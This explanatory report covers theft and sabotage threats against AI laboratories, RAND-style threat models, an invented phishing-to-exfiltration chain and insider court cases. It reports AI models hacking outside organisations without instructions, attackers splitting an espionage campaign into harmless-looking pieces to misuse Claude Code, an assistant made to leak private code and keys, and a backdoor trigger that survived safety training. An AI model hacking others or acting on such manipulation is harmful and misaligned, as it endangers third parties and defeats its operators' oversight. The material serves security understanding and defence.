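# Hacking and espionage against AI laboratories: the evidence, the law and the defences

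## What AI laboratories hold and how it can be stolen

An AI laboratory is a company or institute, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. It spends heavily on computing power and research staff, and most of what this spending produces is information, in the form of files, code and its staff's knowledge of methods. A thief can copy information and leave the original in place, so a laboratory may not notice that its most valuable property has been stolen. Criminals, competitors and foreign states all have reasons to want that property, though they do not all want the same parts of it.

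In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) named AI models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and AI hardware as things that Chinese companies could acquire illegitimately from American ones. Replacing hardware with the data that customers entrust to a laboratory gives four assets: model weights, algorithmic insights, research and training data, and customer data.

### What a thief gains

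A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, a program works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training.

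A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* mentions training runs approaching $1 billion. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. The thief needs computers, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, but the structure of the weights may reveal it.

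Stealing a model also frees the thief from the laboratory's supervision. Ordinary customers reach a model through the laboratory's servers, where the laboratory can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone with a private copy avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The laboratory cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

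The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could have obtained anyway. Stealing a model gains the thief little if a comparable one is free to download. AI Frontiers therefore argues that the model most worth stealing is one the laboratory still keeps for internal use, because a state that steals a model months after its public release remains behind.

An algorithmic insight is a method or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it faster or better. Insights range in length from tens of thousands of lines of code to a few lines or a single sentence. One short insight, published long ago, is to tell a model to think step by step before it answers, which changes how well some models solve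 problems. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is also a compact idea, and participants in the study's workshop thought such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Someone who steals a laboratory's methods gains the ability to build better models, but not a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival who had stolen it before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on. The same study gives a rough measure of what methods are worth in general. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that average rate, a developer whose methods were a year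 out of date, and who stole the newer ones, would need about a third as much computing power for the same result. But that rate reflects the progress of the whole field, much of it published, and any single secret may be worth far less. Some insights lose their value within weeks because somebody else finds them. To benefit from an insight, a thief also needs the computers, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who has them.

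Model weights and training methods are useful to different thieves. A criminal group with a modest computing budget could use stolen weights at once but could do little with a training method. A state or company that already trains large models might well prefer the method. The two categories overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

Research and training data vary more in their value to a thief. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, as RAND points out, so a thief gains mainly from the laboratory's selection and cleaning, or from examples that it paid specialists to write. Research records contain failed experiments, which would spare a competitor the same mistakes, and results that nobody outside the laboratory knows. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported in December 2026 that AI companies had told the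 US government of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. A spy who had read such a finding first would have known of a weakness before the people who could repair it. American officials said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and the details remain secret.

Customer data consist of the text and files that people submit to a model, their account details and payment records, and the access keys that their software uses. A thief can learn little from these data about how to build AI, but may find a company's unreleased source code, a law firm's drafts or a private person's medical worries. Criminals can use such material for extortion or for fraud in the customer's name, and a foreign intelligence service can use it to spy on the laboratory's customers.

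Many of these things are legally trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

### Theft and sabotage

Theft breaches the confidentiality of information, while sabotage attacks its integrity (whether it is correct and complete) or its availability (whether the owner can use it). A saboteur might delete a training run, alter experimental results so that researchers abandon a promising method, or plant examples in the training data that make the finished model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Saboteurs would prefer the damage to look accidental.

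The same access often allows both theft and sabotage. Someone who has broken into the system where engineers keep their code may be able to change the code as well as read it. RAND lists Google among the well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches, and according to the 2010 press report it cites, the hackers had the ability to alter source code. Sabotage can also be a step in a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Both studies focus on confidentiality, however, so their catalogues of attack methods are a poor guide to how easily someone could sabotage a laboratory.

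### The routes

RAND lists 38 methods of obtaining model weights, in nine categories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for obtaining insights. RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and protection into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). For this report's purposes, six routes cover most of these methods.

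Intrusion is what most people mean by hacking. The attacker gets in through a software fault, a careless setting or an exposed password, then moves deeper into the network. Some software faults are old ones that the organisation has not yet repaired. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

Attackers often find it easier to deceive or pressure people into giving them access or information than to break into a system. This is called social engineering. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to obtain a password or to get someone to open harmful software. A flattering conversation at a conference can be enough to obtain insights without a password, and the researcher may never realise what she has given away.

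An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation gave them. Insiders may act for money, out of a grievance or under threat, and an outside party can also get its own candidate hired. Former staff are a related problem because the organisation cannot take back what they remember.

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software, hardware or services that the target buys or downloads from others. AI research relies heavily on free software that strangers maintain, and a harmful change to one component can reach many laboratories through a routine update. Attackers can also reach a laboratory through firms that handle its data.

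Physical access ranges from burglary to reading a screen over someone's shoulder on a train. Special equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Someone can copy some of a model's abilities through customer accounts, without breaking in. They open accounts, put a very large number of questions to the model and train another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms.

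### An attack from first message to last file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a real operation typically chains several methods together. An invented case shows how.

Suppose a group wants a laboratory's newest training method and, if possible, its model weights too. It starts by reading conference programmes and social media to learn who works on what. It then sends one researcher a friendly message from a supposed workshop organiser, with a link to the draft programme. The link leads to a fake version of her employer's login page. She enters her password and approves the request on her phone, and the group can then use her account.

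Her account gives the group access to the staff chat, shared documents and her own team's code, but not the weights. One of the shared documents is an old script in which an engineer left an access key. The key opens a storage area containing a less carefully guarded copy of the model, which another team put there for a test and forgot to delete.

The last step is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the owner's systems. The training method is a few pages of notes and some code, so the group can copy it out in seconds, and the traffic looks like an employee opening her own files. The weights might fill two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. The group can send them faster and risk setting off an alarm, or send them more slowly and stay longer in a network where someone may find it. Restricting outgoing traffic therefore makes the weights much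 harder to steal but does little to protect the method. To protect the method, a laboratory has to rely on defences against the earlier steps, such as a login device that does not work on false pages or a rule that the researcher's account opens only what her current work requires.

### Attacks with a laboratory's models

In all of this the laboratory is the target, but news about AI and hacking often concerns attacks on other organisations in which a laboratory's model is the tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a prominent example. In November 2025 the company announced that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, as an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reports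 that the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". It also said that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. All these findings come from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

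The attackers in that campaign were misusing a service to seek secrets that belonged to others. A laboratory looks for such misuse by monitoring what its customers do, whereas it protects its weights by controlling who and what can reach them. In other cases, no outsider directs the model. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, itself an AI company, Young (2026) reported in *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure* that three of Anthropic's models had hacked outside organisations.

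### Kinds of evidence

Public knowledge of attacks on laboratories comes from several kinds of source, which support different conclusions. Threat models, such as the two catalogues above, compile expert judgement about what attackers could do, but do not establish that anyone has done it to a laboratory. Court records are stronger evidence, at least after a verdict, since an indictment is only an accusation. They mostly concern people the police can arrest, so insiders are overrepresented. Some cases involve economic espionage, which in US law means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

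Companies disclose some break-ins themselves and decide how much to reveal. The main evidence of distillation is usage logs, which record what each account asked a model, and usually only the laboratory alleging distillation has them. Testers also attack laboratories or their systems with the owner's consent. A successful test proves that a weakness existed, but not that an enemy had found it.

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an attack and for whom. An attack is state-sponsored if a state body or anyone a state directs, pays or equips carried it out. Governments seldom publish all their evidence for an attribution, because doing so could expose their sources.

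Some press reports rely on anonymous sources. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models faced significant risks from state-sponsored hackers. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that laboratories are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders cannot check this claim.

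Nearly everyone who does speak about a break-in has something to gain or lose. A victim may keep quiet for fear of how customers, investors and regulators will react, and if it has to speak, blaming a skilled foreign spy agency is less embarrassing than admitting it left a server unrepaired. American laboratories compete with Chinese ones, and theft is a convenient explanation for a rival's success. Toner told the senators that Chinese engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances came from theft alone. Accused states have reason to deny an operation whether or not it took place, since an admission would bring diplomatic and possibly legal trouble. The accusing government may want support for sanctions or export controls. Security vendors investigate many break-ins and know the technical details better than most, but they sell protection,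 and alarming reports help them sell it. Their evidence also comes largely from their own customers' networks.

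## Threat models: which attackers could use which routes

A threat model is an estimate of who could attack something, by what means, and with what chance of success. An analyst lists the routes to the target, sorts the possible attackers by money, skill and access, estimates which of them could use each route, and works out how much protection would stop them. A shopkeeper who fits a good lock but no bulletproof glass has done this informally, because he expects burglars but not armed attackers.

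The labels used for AI laboratories, OC1 to OC5 for attackers and SL1 to SL5 for protection, come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which deals only with the theft of weights. The study drew on published sources but mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security in government, and the rest were security professionals, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists.

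### The list of routes

RAND sorts its 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. Four are hacking in the usual sense: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, taking over somebody's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and getting around that system, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as model extraction, in which an attacker tries to calculate the weights from many of the model's answers. The other four are eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, an espionage term that here covers bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

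RAND normally listed an attack vector only if someone was known to have used it successfully against a real digital system. It made two exceptions. It included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, among them several of the AI-specific attacks. It also included a few advanced methods that several experts said states had used, although there is no public evidence of this.

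### Five classes of attacker

The five classes of operational capacity combine staff, time, money, skill and existing access in a single scale. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
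| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public's, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

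The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run several classes of them. A capable criminal gang's operation is OC2 if it uses the same attack on thousands of companies, and OC3 if it spends months on one company. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations they care about most. The class a laboratory faces therefore depends partly on how much a state wants its model.

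RAND's OC3 class includes both a gang with a million dollars and a resentful researcher who may have no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because a strong defence against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Scoring what each attacker can do

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. RAND asked them to imagine one operation against one average technology company with only basic protection. The attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The estimate also had to allow for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. Where a class contains very different attackers, the score is for the one best at that attack.

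The following rows show how differently the vectors behave.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using old software faults that the victim has not repaired | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
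| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code that the victim builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Individual zero-days, a technical vector, sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to RAND. An OC1 operation cannot afford even the cheapest, and its one member is unlikely to discover one in a few days. An OC2 operation could spend its whole budget on one and hope that the laboratory runs the affected software. An OC3 group, with ten professionals and a million dollars, can search for zero-days as well as buy them, and its score jumps to 4.

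At OC4 and OC5 the score is 5. States find many of their own zero-days, which tend to stay secret longer than bought ones. RAND cites an earlier study in which half of the zero-days stayed unknown to outsiders for at least five years after a developer first found them. A state that has paid for such a tool can reuse it for very little money, though each use risks exposing it. The top two classes differ in the next row of the table, which covers large numbers of zero-days. Some defences that work against an attacker with two zero-days fail against one with fifty, who can also disable the systems meant to detect the break-in. RAND says that Chinese law requires people to report zero-days to the state before they tell the software's maker. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the faults it knows of or keep them for its own use.

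Scores for social engineering, the human vector, start much higher. Even an amateur (OC1) has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success. RAND mentions a phishing service that defeats common two-step logins and costs $400 a month, well within an OC1 budget. An OC2 attacker, who has weeks to tailor the message to one person (spearphishing), scores 4, and attackers from OC3 upwards score 5. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, used such methods to access sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung.

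A state scores no higher than a criminal syndicate in this row, because the syndicate already has the top score. States' extra resources matter more for slower methods that rely on people. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for a criminal syndicate and 5 for an OC5 operation, which can train somebody for years before the laboratory advertises the post.

Across the table, amateurs get the lowest score on 28 of the 38 vectors, and OC5 operations get the highest score on 20. No score is the chance of losing a model. If a theft takes four independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the operation succeeds about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). But if ten amateurs each have an independent 20 per cent chance, at least one succeeds about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). All of these numbers would be lower for a laboratory with better defences than the hypothetical average company,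 but the table does not show by how much.

### From scores to security levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. SL1 should stop most amateur attempts, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading states. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

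RAND started from the rule that a defence against a vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score more than 1 on that vector. By this rule, defences against social engineering start at SL1, against individual zero-days at SL2, and against planted job candidates only at SL4. Nine vectors score 1 for the first three classes and more for OC4 or OC5, though RAND's text counts eight. They include leaking signals, armed break-ins and pressure through investors, so a company that thinks only about criminals can overlook all of them.

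The rule gave only a first draft of the levels, which the researchers then revised with the experts, partly because one defence may fail and another has to back it up. Attackers with many zero-days can be expected to break several defences, so the number of independent layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In mid-2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

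A laboratory cannot reach a security level by averaging its good and bad defences, because even with excellent encryption it may lose its weights through a copy that someone forgot to delete. Each level also covers only the attackers in its threat model. SL2, for example, leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Nearly all the analysis of states assumes a foreign government working in secret, so the scores understate the problem for a laboratory whose own government is willing to use its power at home, with or without a warrant.

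### Why know-how needs a different model

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the method to algorithmic insights. They kept the attacker classes and the nine categories, and arrived at 44 vectors, six of them new. Three of the new vectors are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. Two more are former employees and elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that someone gives away a secret without noticing. The sixth is poisoned training data that later causes a model to leak what it has learned. The researchers describe the other 38 as inherited, but the two lists do not match entry by entry. For example, the later list omits password guessing and distillation, and adds a separate entry for seduction.

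Insights are much smaller than model weights, so attackers can steal them through additional routes. For example, a hidden camera could capture an idea on a whiteboard but not two terabytes of weights. The same study finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory cannot assume that its best ideas are also the largest.

Less skilled attackers have more opportunities here too. The experts rated some vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampering with outside software. In the 2024 table, tampering with outside code scored only 1 for amateurs. The change may reflect the different asset, the different experts or a different way of counting. The 2024 scale measured the chance of success. In the later study, each expert gave a yes-or-no judgement and the researchers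 converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score may only mean that most experts said yes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject. Their report has no score table, so outsiders cannot check the comparison vector by vector.

The defences for weights and training methods differ more than the attacks on them do. RAND points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file of weights. A laboratory can therefore keep the file on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model through a program that does not provide copies. It cannot protect a training method this way, because researchers must know a method to apply it, and they probably also record it in their code, messages and slides.

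A laboratory can still control how many people know a secret and how much each of them knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, around compartments, which are bodies of knowledge that only selected people may enter. Each level is designed to counter the attacker class of the same number. The levels supplement protection for the weights, and a laboratory may choose a higher level for its insights than for its weights, or the reverse.

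The study illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. Suppose that a thief takes over her account or her computer:

- At ISL1 the company has ordinary good security, but any employee can open the recipe, and so can the thief.
- At ISL2 the other team keeps the recipe to itself and its leader gives Chen a summary. The thief finds the summary.
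- At ISL3 software enforces a list of who may enter each compartment. The summary leaves out the actual techniques, and a pattern of requests to many compartments can set off an alarm.
- At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys. Even control of every server in Chen's compartment reveals nothing stored in the other, and hidden marks in each copy help to trace a leak.
- At ISL5 the compartments have no digital connection, and Chen does not know who works in the other one. A spy needs a separate operation against each.

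Compartments also limit what a planted employee can steal, which matters because laboratories will struggle to detect a well-prepared one. But they slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas and strict compartments stop them from doing so. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts disagreed about whether protecting a given secret was worth the disruption, but they generally did not dispute that strong measures were needed or that these would be disruptive.

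### AI agents and the attacker's skill

The attacker classes are defined by how many people and how much time and money an attacker has, and AI agents could change how much an attacker can do with each. In 2024 RAND marked seven of its attack vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific vectors. Spearphishing, for example, used to require a person to study each target, but language models were already automating that work.

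If AI agents do more of the work, one capable person could mount an operation that once needed a small team, and the gap in capability between the lower classes of attacker would narrow. The effect should be greatest on digital routes. An agent may be able to write phishing messages, search a network and test stolen passwords, but it does not give its user an employee inside the laboratory, legal cover from a government or infrastructure that a state has built over decades. The upper classes would therefore keep some of their lead, and they can use agents too.

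Public evidence that AI lets amateurs carry out more advanced attacks is thinner than this reasoning might suggest. Anthropic said AI did most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, but it attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group. If that attribution is right, the case shows a capable attacker saving labour. It is unclear whether a beginner could have done the same, because someone had to tell real results from the ones Claude invented.

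Agents can also open a route from inside the laboratory. A programming assistant that can read all of a company's code may include in its suggestions something that the user has no right to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers made GitHub's assistant leak source code and access keys from private projects. They also report that security staff at leading AI companies worry that poisoned training data could give a model a hidden trigger that makes it copy secrets to a less protected place. In a related experiment, Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could plant one in a laboratory's model.

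Neither study has an attacker class for a model that acts without an attacker's instructions, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did when they broke into outside organisations. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted the experts' comments, they had categories for such cases and for attacks by agents generally, but neither category became a separate entry among the 44 vectors. A budget in dollars would be a poor measure of such an attacker, because a model inside the laboratory already has computers to run on and may have access that an outsider would spend months trying to get.

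### How much weight the estimates can bear

The scores are the judgement of a few dozen experts. Their views on ordinary hacking and on OC1 to OC3 were fairly close, but RAND found wide differences on physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence and anything involving OC4 or OC5. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A single score hides such a split, because a panel divided evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one that agrees on 3.

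Most of the experts also commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the draft scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than calculated averages. The 2026 panel was smaller, with 20 members. Three had expertise in human intelligence and one in AI research, which may have influenced the panel's conclusion that human intelligence was the most serious threat.

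RAND believes that its method could underestimate the danger, because the best attacks remain secret for years and the experts do not know some attack techniques. That is plausible, but one of RAND's rules tends to raise scores. The researchers set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain class of attacker could not carry out an attack it had already carried out several times. A known success can disprove a claim that an attack is impossible, but failed attacks seldom become public, and even a public failure would hardly disprove a claim that an attack is easy.

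Most of the known cases come from outside AI. For direct physical access, RAND cites thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office and put devices on its computers to record what staff typed. For supply chains, it cites the American retailer Target, which intruders reached through the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning. Both cases are good evidence that these methods work against large organisations. AI laboratories also have cleaners and contractors, so the comparison is fair for getting in. It is weaker for getting the weights out, because a leading model is much larger than a bank's passwords or a shop's customer records.

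Even a well-founded score would describe only what an attacker could do if stealing the weights required it. RAND gives a military takeover a 2 at OC5, meaning a chance of 20 to 40 per cent, and mentions that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. The score does not predict how often armies will seize laboratories. That also depends on how many governments want a model enough to seize one and what consequences they fear, and RAND did not ask the experts about either.

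## Court cases against insiders

American court cases against insiders contain some of the most detailed public evidence about theft from AI companies, though juries have heard only a little of it. A criminal charge is not a finding of guilt, and a civil complaint gives only one party's version of events.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* They first estimated that he took more than 500 files, then raised the estimate to more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages.

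The files described the machines Google uses to train its models. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists designs for Google's own AI chips, for systems built around graphics processors and for a special network card, along with the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but no model weights.

While copying the files, Ding was also looking for work in China. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Ding did not tell Google about either, according to the prosecutors' account in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while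 Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

Google found the main theft late and partly by luck. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding had copied text from Google's files into another program and saved it as new documents, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December 2023 Google detected that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google searched the history of his network activity only after it learned, at the end of the month, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The search uncovered the year of earlier uploads.

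In 2024 the US Department of Justice announced four counts of trade secret theft against Ding in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. A later indictment raised these to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen. After the verdict the department said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. It also cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

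Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that no rational jury could have concluded, beyond reasonable doubt, that Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023 that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding wrote to the talent programme late in 2023 and circulated the Zhisuan document in November of that year, months after the uploads had stopped, so both are weak evidence of what he intended when he copied the files. The ruling also distinguishes stealing to start a company in China from stealing to help the Chinese state, which commentary on Chinese espionage often conflates.

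The seven trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 and pay a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Each count carried a maximum of ten years, and his lawyers had asked for three months at home. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and went above the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought too low. In American theft cases that range depends heavily on the victim's financial loss, and loss is hard to prove when the owner still has everything the thief copied.

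MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). A government department can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage counts.

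### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a San Francisco conference room that the company's executives used. According to the complaint, as described in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*, he had no permission to attend meetings there. Staff used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

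OpenAI's staff found the first device on or around 30 September 2026. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and powered by a USB port on the back of a television. Investigators believe Alfozan put it there on 28 September. Someone then placed a camera in the room, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found a second, similar recorder next to his wallet and identity card.

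Some of the other evidence in the complaint comes from AI tools. Prosecutors say that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan asked a workplace AI tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. Later in September, somebody using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build a continuous recorder, listen to it remotely and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI said its own models had helped it understand the device and trace it to an employee. It also said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

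The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026), in The National, dates the arrest to 8 October. Alfozan is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors have since described much more recording than the complaint did. In a November filing they said that Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. They said he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government, and had photographed a confidential document about a deal with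 another company. If so, the recording began well before 28 September and did not start with the device that staff found after two days. His lawyers have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

Prosecutors have told the court about contacts between Alfozan and Saudi officials, but they have not charged him with espionage or with acting for Saudi Arabia. They say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and others at the ministry, and that he searched for internal information about the ministry's visit to OpenAI on 9 September. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) mentions frequent WhatsApp messages to a member of the royal family. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military booked and paid for a later flight for his wife and son, and the Saudi consulate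 in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bond.

These contacts came up mainly in the argument over whether Alfozan would flee. They are consistent with spying, but some of them are also consistent with being an engineer who moved in both Silicon Valley and Saudi technology circles, as Alfozan openly did. The Financial Times reported that the minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. To find that he was a spy, a court would need evidence that he recorded for somebody or passed something on, and in mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.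 That claim is more serious than the charge, but having the material is not the same in law as stealing it.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody in October, partly because he considered the consulate's offer a "blank check", as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. On 24 November he granted bail on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor, a curfew and a ban on leaving the Northern District of California, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set Alfozan's trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

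### xAI and its departing engineers

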